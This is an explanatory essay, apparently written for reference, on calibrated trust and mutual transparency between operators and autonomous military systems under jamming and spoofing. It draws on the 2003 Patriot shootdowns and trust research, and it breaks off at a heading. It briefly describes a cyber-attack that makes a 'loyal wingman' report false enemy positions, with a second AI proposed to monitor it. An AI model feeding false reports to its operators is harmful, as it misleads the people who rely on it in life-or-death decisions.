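# Trust and mutual transparency between human operators and autonomous systems in contested electromagnetic and combat environments

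## The setting, the parties and the question

Armed forces use uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats for scouting, supply and attack. Most of these machines work under the direction of a person some distance away, and the two usually communicate by radio. In a contested electromagnetic environment, an adversary blocks, falsifies or listens to radio, radar and satellite navigation signals. Communication becomes unreliable, and person and machine each have to act even though reports from the other may be late, missing or false. Researchers study how much the person should rely on the machine in such conditions, and what the machine should share about its state, its reasons, the outcome it expects and its uncertainty. They call this sharing transparency, and describe it as mutual, or bidirectional, when the person shares the same things with the machine.

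A typical case might begin with an operator flying an uncrewed aircraft towards a supply truck behind enemy lines. Ten kilometres from the truck, satellite navigation fails. The aircraft then estimates its position from its speed and heading, and the estimate gets worse by the minute. Next, the operator's video breaks into blocks and freezes. The onboard camera still works, so the aircraft's computer has a sharp image of the road. It also has an estimate of its position error and a battery reading, but none of this information reaches the operator. Meanwhile, the operator has heard over another radio that a friendly patrol has moved up to the same road, which the aircraft's computer has not been told.

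The details are invented, but the pattern is common. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, explains that Russian jamming often cuts the operator's signal shortly before impact. Many Ukrainian drones therefore carry a "target lock". The operator marks the target, and software keeps the drone on it through the last seconds even if the drone loses satellite positioning, video and the command link. Once the command link is lost, the operator cannot change the flight in response to new information, such as word of the patrol.

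### What an adversary can do to a signal

An adversary can block a signal (jamming), falsify it (spoofing), intercept it or trace its source. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares a drone's radio signal to a song from a speaker. The simplest jammer is like a bigger speaker that drowns out the song. A more sophisticated one is like a second rapper performing at the same speed, so that the listener can't tell the two voices apart. In spoofing, the receiver takes a false signal for a real one. Secret's unit has sent drones commands that seemed to come from the drones' own operators.

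An adversary can intercept and locate signals without transmitting, using only a receiver. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026) from the Association of Old Crows, a professional body for electronic warfare, therefore classes passive listening as "electronic support" and jamming and spoofing as "electronic attack". In practice, listening comes first, and its purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ground Electronic Warfare*, written for the US Congress, is to learn how to avoid, jam or deceive the other side's radars and radios. *Electronic Warfare*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, adds targeting as a purpose.

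| What the adversary does | Effect on sensing | Effect on navigation | Effect on communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Noise hides real objects from radar | The receiver loses its satellite position and the aircraft falls back on an estimate | Video, reports and orders arrive in pieces or not at all |
| Falsifies | Radar shows objects that do not exist, or real ones in the wrong place | The receiver computes a position that looks sound and is wrong | The machine accepts an enemy's command, or the operator an enemy's report |
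| Intercepts | A radar's own pulses betray what kind of radar it is | Little, since a satellite receiver only listens | The enemy reads poorly protected messages, and learns something from the mere amount of traffic |
| Locates the sender | A radar gives away its position; a camera does not | Little, unless the aircraft broadcasts where it is | Any transmission can draw fire on the operator or the aircraft |

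Jamming leaves a gap in communication that someone can notice. A successful spoof leaves no such gap, so neither partner has a reason to doubt what it has received. An adversary can also intercept a message or locate its sender without damaging the message. This makes sending risky, which matters for any scheme that requires two partners to tell each other more.

The threats also worsen one another. According to Military Embedded Systems' *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* (2026), jamming often pushes units onto less secure radios, where the enemy can find them more easily. The author, Dan Moran, has a commercial interest because he runs a defence contractor's secure communications business, but the mechanism is plausible.

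Conditions also change. Some jammed drones fly on, while others turn back to where they last had a stable signal. Secret's unit learned to switch its jammer on and off to make the second kind circle until they ran out of fuel. He also admits that a change in Russian programming or hardware can leave his unit unable, overnight, to bring down a drone. An operator's experience of what a machine can do, or of what the enemy can do to it, may be out of date within a day.

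One way to prevent jamming is to control a drone through a trailing fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that such drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable protects only the link between one drone and its operator, not the other radios through which the operator learns where friendly troops are.

### Operators, automated aids and autonomous systems

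The operator is the person who directs, supervises or relies on the system during a mission. The definition includes those who rely on the system because many people depend on a machine they cannot steer. *Manned-Unmanned Teaming (MUM-T)*, a 2024 conference paper by Samsó Pericón on crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, lists the five levels in STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for controlling uncrewed aircraft. At level 1 a user receives the aircraft's data second-hand, and at level 2 directly. Level 3 adds control of the payload, such as the camera. Level 4 adds control of the aircraft, except for launch and recovery, which level 5 includes. An infantry officer at level 1 may make life-or-death decisions based on an image without being able to have the aircraft take another.

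An automated aid senses, classifies or recommends while a person decides. Software that draws a box round a vehicle in a video and labels it "tank" is an aid. An autonomous system chooses some of its own actions toward a goal and within limits set by people. The NATO definition that Samsó Pericón adopts is similar but adds that the system follows "an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". An operator using an aid can look at the vehicle before anything happens, whereas an autonomous system may act before anyone has had a chance to look.

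The difference also affects how much existing research can prove about autonomous systems. CSET's *Trusted Partners*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that much of the research on trust between people and machines deals with automated or older expert systems, and notably less with autonomous ones. A result from an automated aid may well apply to an autonomous aircraft, but researchers have to show that it does.

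People and machines can divide the work in several ways. The person may approve each action before the machine takes it. The person may watch the machine act and step in to stop it. Or the machine may act alone, within limits of time, place and task that people fixed beforehand. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons, draws similar lines according to who selects the target:

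- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The common name is "human in the loop".
- An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can intervene and end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. This is "human on the loop".
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention. This is "human out of the loop". The directive treats supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon.

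These labels describe a weapon's design, but jamming can change how much control a person has over it in mid-flight. A drone with a target lock counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, yet nobody can call it off in the last seconds. If a supervised weapon loses its link, its supervisor can no longer intervene. The directive partly allows for this by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commanders intended, or else break off or request more input from the operator. A weapon that has lost contact can't request input, so it can only break off.

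These terms are less settled than the list suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons notes that international forums have no agreed definition and that the American directive excludes unarmed platforms. Its categories therefore don't cover an unarmed scouting drone that finds its own way home. A single aircraft may also navigate on its own but need a person's approval to fire. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, complains that people routinely confuse the categories.

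*Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, illustrates the difficulty of defining autonomy. It says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but also that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The paper is clearer about current practice. Most uncrewed systems still depend on a continuous link to a person, and without it most of them crash or drift off course. A single strike by a small piloted drone takes three to six people. The paper also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Department of Defense to update its directive within 90 days, so the definitions above may not last.

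### Datalinks and identification

Two kinds of equipment carry much of the information that operators and machines exchange. One is the tactical datalink, a radio network over which aircraft, ships, radars and command posts share their positions, detections and orders in a fixed format. Link 16 is the datalink that American and allied forces share most widely. It is meant to give them all the same picture, so that a radar crew can see an aircraft that only a distant ship has detected.

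Identification friend or foe (IFF) has the narrower job of recognizing friendly aircraft. One side sends a coded radio signal, and friendly aircraft reply automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is poor evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft may also fail to reply if its set is broken, its code is wrong or its receiver is jammed.

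Identification and data sharing both failed in the Iraq war of 2003, when American Patriot air defence batteries shot down coalition aircraft. According to a summary in Military Embedded Systems, an inquiry by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the identification systems performed poorly in crowded airspace. It also found that the batteries exchanged so little data with other radars that their crews lacked a full view of the sky. Crews seldom have time to fill such gaps by asking others. Moran puts the interval from detecting a low-flying cruise missile to intercepting it at 60 to 90 seconds.

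### The claim and its four premises

If the trouble is that each side lacks what the other has, the obvious remedy is for each to show it. Samsó Pericón makes the strongest version of that claim. Under the uncertainty of a contested environment, she writes, "only transparency between autonomous system and humans can ensure an effective way to exchange". Her reason is that watching what a platform does is not enough to understand it, and that people need a view of the stages by which it reached its decision. She does not set the argument out in steps or test it by experiment. Taken apart, it needs four premises:

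1. Each side lacks facts that the other has.
2. Reliance without those facts will be misplaced.
3. Showing one's state and reasons supplies the facts.
4. Nothing else can.

Few people would quarrel with the opening premise, and the scene with the truck and the patrol is an instance of it.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the premise about misplaced reliance. Suppose an aircraft finds its target on 90% of undisturbed flights and 40% of jammed ones, and the enemy jams 40 of every 100 flights. An operator who cannot tell which flights are jammed, and relies on the aircraft every time, gets 54 + 16 = 70 successes. An operator who can tell could replace the 40 jammed flights with a scouting team. If the team succeeds 60% of the time, the total rises to 54 + 24 = 78. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, it finds 12 targets where the jammed aircraft would have found 16, so the operator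 does best to use the aircraft anyway, and knowing about the jamming does not increase the number of successes.

So a missing fact makes reliance misplaced only when it would have changed the decision. How often that happens in combat is debatable. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on soldiers working with an uncrewed ground vehicle, calls for transparency in both directions, yet concludes from a vignette that one-way trust might be enough. In the vignette, the soldiers trust the vehicle within defined bounds, the vehicle does not trust them back, and the mission succeeds as long as the vehicle is reliable and people keep oversight. A single vignette proves little, but it gives some reason to doubt that the exchange has to be mutual.

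The dispute over the third premise concerns the difference between displaying a fact and conveying it. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024), a survey of the field, holds that real-time transparency is crucial for trust and situational awareness. It also warns that information from autonomous systems can overwhelm the people who receive it. In a contested environment, a message may also fail to arrive, come from the enemy, or reveal its sender.

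The premise that "nothing else can" has the most opponents, and Samsó Pericón's own recommendations are hard to reconcile with it. In her example, a cyber-attack on a joint mission causes a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that supports a crewed one in flight, to report false enemy positions. She proposes that a second AI on a separate network monitor the first and take over if it behaves abnormally. She also calls effective cyber protection a prerequisite for everything else. The Department of Defense likewise asks for transparent feedback on a weapon's status, but as one of several requirements, including realistic tests against enemy countermeasures, trained operators, and limits on time and area.

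A defender of the claim could reply that test results and agreed limits are also facts about the machine, which the operator learns before the mission instead of during it. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what "transparency" means. If it covers everything an operator ever learns about a machine, the claim can hardly be false. If it means what the operator and the machine show each other during the mission, then testing, fixed limits and a second AI are alternatives to transparency, and experiments and combat records can provide evidence for or against the claim.

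## Trust, reliance and what calibration requires

Judging whether reliance is misplaced requires a standard for well-placed reliance. Everyday talk of "trusting" a machine does not distinguish between what the operator thinks of it, what the operator does with it and how well it works. In combat these often do not match, and fixing one may not change the others.

### Attitude, act and performance

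*Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that another agent, whether a person or a machine, will help one reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability means that the person who trusts has something to lose. An officer about to call in artillery based on software's label for a vehicle risks a great deal if the label is wrong. Trust is hardly involved when an instructor watches software label vehicles in an old video, because the instructor loses nothing if a label is wrong.

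Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, or as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See prefer to define it as an attitude because attitudes come between beliefs and actions. People's beliefs about a machine shape their attitude to it, the attitude shapes what they intend to do, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. The resulting action is reliance, which means using what the machine reports or does. Workload, self-confidence or a shortage of time can change reliance without changing the attitude, so a researcher who treated reliance as trust could not separate the effects of trust from those of the other factors.

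An air defence officer may distrust the software that classifies radar contacts and still rely on it. When a contact appears that may be a low-flying cruise missile, he has about a minute to respond and no time to check the software's label by other means, so he fires based on it. A drone pilot may be in the opposite position. She has seen target lock work dozens of times and trusts it, but her battalion has ordered pilots to steer by hand to the end because friendly troops are near the road, so she leaves it switched off.

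Trustworthiness is how well the system performs the task under current conditions, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. The trustworthiness of a drone that navigates by satellite can drop within seconds when a jammer comes on. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness and changes with it. Trust that exceeds trustworthiness is over-trust, and trust that falls below it is under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust.

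Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), named the corresponding mistakes in behaviour. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let its output bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See describe cases of both. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

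According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rarely there is something to detect. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass a sensor and 20 of them are hostile. Software that flags 90% of the hostile vehicles and only 10% of the others will flag 18 hostile vehicles and 98 harmless ones, so roughly five alarms in six are false. An operator who starts to ignore the alarms is responding sensibly to experience, but will also ignore the 18 real ones.

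Misuse often goes with over-trust and disuse with under-trust, but one can't infer the attitude from the act. If the label is wrong, the distrustful officer's shot looks like over-trust to anyone who later reads the record. Teaching him about the software's weaknesses would not have prevented the shot, because he already knew them.

### An aid with two success rates

An invented example shows what calibration involves. An automated aid classifies vehicles correctly 90% of the time in clear conditions and 60% of the time under jamming, and each condition holds half the time. The operator working alone is right 70% of the time in both conditions. The operator's trust in the aid stays at 75%.

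That trust matches the aid's average capability, (90 + 60) / 2 = 75, but it is wrong throughout the mission because it is 15 points too low in clear conditions and 15 points too high under jamming. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, which occurs when a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust, in this case a single value.

The operator could follow any of these policies:

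- Always relying on the aid gives 75% correct.
- Never relying on it gives 70%.
- Relying on it only in clear conditions gives (90 + 70) / 2 = 80%.

The gain from switching depends on reading the conditions correctly. Let *q* be the share of the time for which the operator's belief about the conditions is true, and suppose that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. The percentage correct is then

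½[90*q* + 70(1 − *q*)] + ½[70*q* + 60(1 − *q*)] = 65 + 15*q*.

With perfect knowledge (*q* = 1), the result is the 80% above. When *q* falls to two thirds, it is 75%, no better than always relying on the aid. An operator who reads the conditions less well than that would do better to rely on the aid every time.

Noticing a change in conditions late has the same effect as guessing badly. If conditions change every ten minutes and the operator notices after four, the operator's belief about them is true 60% of the time and the result is 74%. This operator does worse than someone who ignores jamming, despite knowing both of the aid's success rates exactly.

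Recognizing jamming is also of little use to an operator who cannot act on that knowledge. Suppose the operator always recognizes jamming, but standing orders or lack of time force the operator to use the aid in half of the jammed cases. The success rate under jamming is then 65%, midway between the aid's rate and the operator's own, and the overall success rate is 77.5%.

Calibrated trust therefore requires an operator to know how well the machine performs under current conditions and to learn promptly when those conditions change. For that trust to lead to well-placed reliance, the operator also needs the time and authority to choose an alternative to the machine.

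Switching away from a jammed machine helps only if the alternative, such as a scouting team replacing an aircraft, performs better. If jamming also degrades the operator's own view of the vehicles, and unaided success drops from 70% to 55%, switching away from the aid during jamming gives an overall success rate of (90 + 55) / 2 = 72.5%, while always relying on it gives 75%. The operator should then keep using the aid, even though it deserves the same low trust as before.

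### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure of calibration is the operator's reported trust minus the machine's success rate, with both on the same scale. A positive gap means over-trust and a negative gap means under-trust. In the example the gap averages zero, so a researcher who took one rating at the end of the mission would report perfect calibration. Calculating the gap separately for clear and jammed periods reveals the miscalibration, if the researcher knows which periods were jammed. A rating is also not quite a probability, because someone who answers "75 out of 100" may not mean that the aid will be right three times in four.

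The success rate is hard to choose. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks that continually estimated the user's trust and subtracted an estimate of its own trustworthiness. Fifteen people used it. The trustworthiness estimate started at 0.925, the underlying language model's score on a general benchmark. Users' trust, measured by questionnaire, started at an average of 0.658. Every session began with the user classed as under-trusting, before anyone had asked the chatbot a question.

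The users may have been right about how the system would perform on their particular task, since a difference between two numbers is not enough to determine which is wrong. The equivalent mistake with a drone would be to use its success rate on the test range as the standard for a jammed valley.

Figures from *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) illustrate how this choice can even reverse the verdict. The study had no human participants. Five simulated operators worked with five simulated robots, and programmed rules raised or lowered a trust score in response to successes, failures and messages. Kalluri ran each of five scenarios 50 times and reported a "calibration error" for each scenario, without giving a formula. The reported errors are within 0.3 points of the difference between the operators' average trust and the reliability Kalluri had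 set for the robots. The table also shows the difference between average trust and the share of tasks that succeeded. Both differences were calculated before rounding.

| Scenario | Trust at start | Trust at end | Set reliability | Tasks that succeeded | Trust minus reliability | Trust minus task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 58.6 | 70 | 50.8 | −11.4 | +7.9 |
| Trust recovery | 20 | 38.2 | 90 | 63.8 | −51.8 | −25.6 |
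| High workload | 50 | 61.4 | 70 | 50.9 | −8.6 | +10.5 |
| Unreliable robot | 70 | 73.2 | 40 | 33.4 | +33.2 | +39.8 |
| "Optimal" | 50 | 62.6 | 82 | 57.0 | −19.4 | +5.6 |

In the baseline, high-workload and "optimal" scenarios, the simulated operators trust too little by one standard and too much by the other. The standards differ because success depends on factors such as human skill as well as the robot's reliability. An operator deciding whether to rely on a robot presumably cares most about whether the task will succeed.

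In Kalluri's simulation, the unreliable robot ended with the highest trust and the lowest success, and Kalluri concludes that long contact with bad automation can inflate trust. The high trust may instead reflect its starting value, which Kalluri set at 70, higher than in any other scenario. It rose by only three points, and across the five scenarios the order of final trust follows the order of starting trust. Oddly, trust rose even though two tasks in three failed, but that follows from the program's rules, and the program reproduced only four of the eight correlations with trust that Kalluri had taken from studies of real people. The over-trust in this simulation is therefore a hypothesis to test on human operators.

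When Kalluri varied only the robots' transparency, it accounted for 17% of the variation in trust and no more than 3% of the variation in task success. This result also reflects the program's rules, but real designers could likewise build a display that makes operators trust a machine more without making them better at using it.

Signal detection analysis uses counts of decisions instead of ratings. The operator decides correctly by accepting a right recommendation from the aid or rejecting a wrong one, and errs by accepting a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one. For 200 vehicles in the example, half of them under jamming, the policies compare as follows.

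| Policy | Correct acceptances | Wrong acceptances | Correct rejections | Wrong rejections | Vehicles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rely | 150 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Never rely | 0 | 0 | 50 | 150 | 140 |
| Rely only in clear conditions | 90 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 160 |

The operator who relies on the aid only in clear conditions accepts 90 of its 150 right recommendations (60%) and 10 of its 50 wrong ones (20%). Psychologists express the difference as a sensitivity score, *d′* = *z*(0.60) − *z*(0.20) = 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09, where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Someone who accepted 60% of all recommendations by tossing a weighted coin would score zero. Unlike the trust gap, this method measures the ability to tell good advice from bad separately from a general readiness to say yes.

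The counts can also mislead. The operator who classifies the most vehicles correctly makes only 130 correct decisions to accept or reject, against 150 for the operator who accepts everything, because the count leaves out what happens after a rejection. If the operator's mistakes are independent of the aid's, the operator correctly classifies 42 of the 60 vehicles on which rejecting the aid was counted as wrong, and 28 of the 40 on which it was right.

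Signal detection analysis also requires knowing which recommendations were correct. An experimenter knows this in advance, but a patrol that rejects the label "hostile" and lets a truck pass may never learn who was in it. The counts also omit the operator's reasons. An officer who fired because he had no time to check the software's advice is recorded as accepting it, as is one who believed it.

### How trust changes and spreads

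When conditions can change within seconds, an operator's trust has to change with them, but in experiments it doesn't always. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to identify the dominant colour in a display with the help of an automated recommendation. Across 300 trials, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for another. Trust started high in the first group and declined as the aid got worse, but it also declined in the second group, even though the aid was improving. In a second experiment, where the aid improved from 70% to 100%, trust rose.

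Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust recovers with difficulty after people have worked with a poor system, and advise people to start using automation only once it is reliable enough. In a contested environment, an operator may not be able to choose when they first use a system. Someone who meets a new drone on a heavily jammed day might go on distrusting it after the jamming stops. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't show it, because no group saw reliability drop and then return, and the participants were judging colours. The results also suggest that the aid's reliability had more influence on people's trust as they became more confident in their own ability at the task. Perhaps they were better able to tell when the aid was wrong. If so, an operator who has lost their own view of the scene would find it harder to adjust their trust.

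Trust may also stay the same when it should fall. In Ding and colleagues' sessions with the chatbot, the observers recorded 25 drops in its performance, and in 16 cases the estimate of the user's trust didn't change. About 85% of that estimate came from whether the user accepted the chatbot's answer and the rest from the user's ratings, so it mostly measured reliance rather than trust. The users may have missed the flaws, or noticed them and carried on. The study can't establish which, because it had 15 participants and the observers introduced faults when they saw fit.

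An operator with several machines must also judge what one machine's failure implies about the others. Psychologists use the term "pull-down effect" for cases where a single unreliable component lowers trust in the whole system. *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, a study by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and four co-authors, tested for this effect, as Dolan (2024) describes in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots supervised four uncrewed aircraft at a time in a realistic cockpit simulator. They watched for errors, reported odd behaviour and picked one aircraft to strike a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one of the aircraft was unreliable.

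The bad aircraft demanded more mental effort from the pilots but did not significantly lower their trust in the others. Giving the aircraft different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no detectable difference. Lyons stresses that this was a single small study. With 13 pilots, it could easily have missed a modest pull-down effect.

Whether a pilot should trust each aircraft separately depends on why one failed. A loose cable in one drone is no reason to doubt the others, but jamming probably affects every drone in the area. Suppose the success rates from the worked example apply to a group of drones that are either all jammed or all clear, with even odds, and one drone makes a mistake that the operator recognizes. Mistakes happen 40% of the time under jamming and 10% without it, so the probability of jamming rises from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. The expected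 success rate of the other drones falls from 75% to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%. That is below the operator's own 70%, so one drone's error justifies setting aside the reports of all of them.

Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a machine's functions and modes. Specific trust helped in the simulator, where faults were confined to individual aircraft. But under jamming, an operator who treated each drone as a separate case would be slow to recognize the jamming.

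### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot batteries that shot down coalition aircraft in Iraq are a common example of over-trust. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led a review of the incidents, describes them in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and later classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a tactical ballistic missile. Batteries destroyed both aircraft and killed three aircrew.

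American batteries carried out eleven engagements during the campaign. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles and the other two were against the friendly aircraft, which gives the often-quoted fratricide rate of 18%. If every launch counts as an accepted recommendation, the rate covers nine correct acceptances and two wrong ones. It excludes any contacts that the software misclassified and the crews rightly did not engage, so it does not measure how well the crews could tell a good classification from a bad one.

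Hawley (2017) reconstructs the second incident in more detail in *Patriot Wars*. Patriot can work in semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorize each launch, or automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so they could not fire.

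Then radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either didn't know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor closed in, its seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

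The crew saw a track labeled as a ballistic missile, but there was no missile, and they had little data from other radars to check the track against. An Army board of inquiry nevertheless held that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls that hindsight bias and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged the F/A-18. The board's reports were still secret when he wrote his first account, which makes the dispute hard for outsiders to judge.

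Hawley traces the cause back many years. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without working out what the rest was or whether people could do it. He calls this "undisciplined automation", which he defines much as Parasuraman and Riley define automation abuse. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the fault and the Army did not cover it in crew training. That training consisted largely of rote drills, and units tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

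Meanwhile, the operators' role had changed from controlling the system by hand to supervising it, which requires long periods of vigilance followed by a very quick decision. Hawley doubts that people can do this reliably. He has a stake in the question, since he had warned against the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and events bore him out. But his account of the tests and the training does not depend on that, and the board of inquiry also criticized the drills.

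Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's review, spoke of the operators' "absolute trust in automation". However, Hawley's accounts contain no measurement of the crews' trust before the shootdowns. Over-trust can explain the shootdowns only if there is evidence for it besides the fact that a battery fired at the wrong object, because otherwise the term only redescribes what happened.

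There is some evidence of how crews regarded Patriot before the Tornado was shot down. Hawley describes a culture in which they learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) adds that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. It also reports that in some of the incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track. That looks like over-trust in the full sense, a belief in the software that its test record did not support and that led people to approve its mistakes. But the Army had taught them this belief, and a crew who had never heard about the test results could not correct it.

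The explanation fits the F/A-18 case much less well, because by then the commanders trusted the system less and had acted on their doubts by holding the launchers back. The tactical director lacked an accurate idea of the batteries' mode and of what his order would do in that mode. Stronger doubts about the software's classifications would not have corrected this, but a clear display of the mode might have. This partly supports the claim that the machine must show its state, although differently worded orders or a launcher that needed separate permission to fire could also have saved the aircraft.

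Reducing trust is not a safe general remedy either. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, a similar air defence system on US Navy ships, whose crews learn to put human judgement first. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported it as military and descending. The crew may have misread a display that they would have believed, so the same objection applies to calling this under-trust.

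The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to question the system about its classifications. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes another change, a setting called Weapon Safe, in which Patriot fires only after an operator explicitly consents. This would have stopped the launch that the tactical director never intended. But a wrong label would look just as convincing, and an operator who must decide within seconds may still consent to fire.

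## Degraded sensors and what operators are told about them

An operator who must approve a Patriot launch could better judge the label on the screen if they knew how well the sensors behind it were working at that moment. Even when no enemy is sending it false signals, a machine can report only some of its weaknesses accurately, others only in part, and some not at all.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

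Noisy readings scatter around the true value. A laser rangefinder aimed at a parked truck 1,500 metres away might return 1,488 metres, then 1,517, then 1,496. The machine can measure this scatter and report it. If a single reading is typically off by 20 metres and the errors are independent, the average of four readings is typically off by 20/√4 = 10 metres. But scatter shows only random error. If a badly adjusted rangefinder adds 50 metres to every reading, the readings still agree with one another, and the machine would report a wrong distance with great precision.

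A reading is missing when, for example, video freezes, the satellite position is lost or the radar stops scanning a sector. A machine can report that a reading is missing and for how long, and it can often estimate how much the gap matters. Suppose an aircraft loses satellite navigation while flying at 20 metres per second with a compass that may be wrong by two degrees. After five minutes, it has flown 6 kilometres and may be 6,000 × sin 2° ≈ 210 metres to one side of its estimated position. The machine can show the operator this margin as it grows. It usually can't report why a reading is missing, such as why an IFF signal went unanswered.

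A system may also meet conditions it was not built or trained for. This is a particular problem for software that learns to recognize objects from labelled examples. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes tools that detect, track and label items on a soldier's screen if the object is in the system's digital library. A truck under a welded anti-drone cage may resemble nothing in the library, even though the camera works and the image is sharp. Software can partly report this kind of uncertainty by comparing each new image with its training examples and flagging the unusual ones. It would probably flag the caged truck, but it would not flag an ordinary pickup of a model that a militia started using last week, because the pickup looks the same as before.

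The hardest case is a fault that the system has not detected. A display may go on showing old replies as if they were current, or a receiver may have lost half its sensitivity and still pass its start-up test. The system can't report such a fault, and its other reports will look normal. Engineers can only try to detect more faults, by adding self-tests or comparing one sensor with another. Comparison fails if both sensors depend on the same clock, cable or software, because one fault can then affect both.

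### Honest confidence

Many aids attach a confidence level to each label, such as "hostile, 80%". These levels are accurate if about 80% of the labels reported at 80% are right, and likewise for every other value. Testers can check this by grouping an aid's labels by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. Here are invented results for 1,000 labels on a test range.

| Stated confidence | Labels | Right | Share right |
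|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| 70% | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| 50% | 200 | 130 | 65% |

The aid's stated confidence matches its accuracy at 90% and 70% but is too low at 50%. Matching accuracy isn't enough to make confidence useful. The aid was right 770 times in all, so it could have reported 77% for every label and matched its overall accuracy perfectly, but the operator couldn't have told which labels to check.

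The larger difficulty is that the test measures accuracy only under the conditions in which it took place. Suppose that half the trucks in the training images were hostile, and that a certain appearance was four times as common among hostile trucks as among others. The software learns to report "hostile, 80%" for that appearance, and on similar roads it is right 80% of the time. Operators then use it on a road where only one truck in ten is hostile. The odds that a truck with that appearance is hostile are now 4 × (1/9) = 0.44, which is a probability of 31%. The screen still shows 80%, because neither the sensor nor the software has changed.

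If the operator knows the new share of hostile trucks, the same arithmetic easily corrects this error. A change in the trucks' appearance is harder to correct. If, in fog, the images that used to favour "hostile" by four to one favour it by only three to two, the label is right 60% of the time even with the original mix of trucks. Nobody can calculate that figure without a fair number of examples from the fog. With 25 checked labels, an aid that is right 80% of the time will usually score between 64% and 96%, so a score of 68% would be weak evidence that the aid had become less accurate. In combat, people may never find out whether 25 labels were right, or they may find out only after the fog has lifted.

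How much harm a wrong confidence score does also depends on what the operator can see. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues at the University of New South Wales in Canberra showed people simulated battlefield scenes, with or without labels from vision AI, and asked them to shoot or hold fire. The labels had no significant influence, good or bad, in fairly simple scenes where people felt confident in their own perception. The researchers conclude that both the ethical alarm and the optimism about such tools may be premature. Their result offers little reassurance about contested environments, because a drone operator usually looks through the same camera as the software. Fog that makes the label less reliable also obscures the view the operator would use to check it.

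### What a missing IFF reply means

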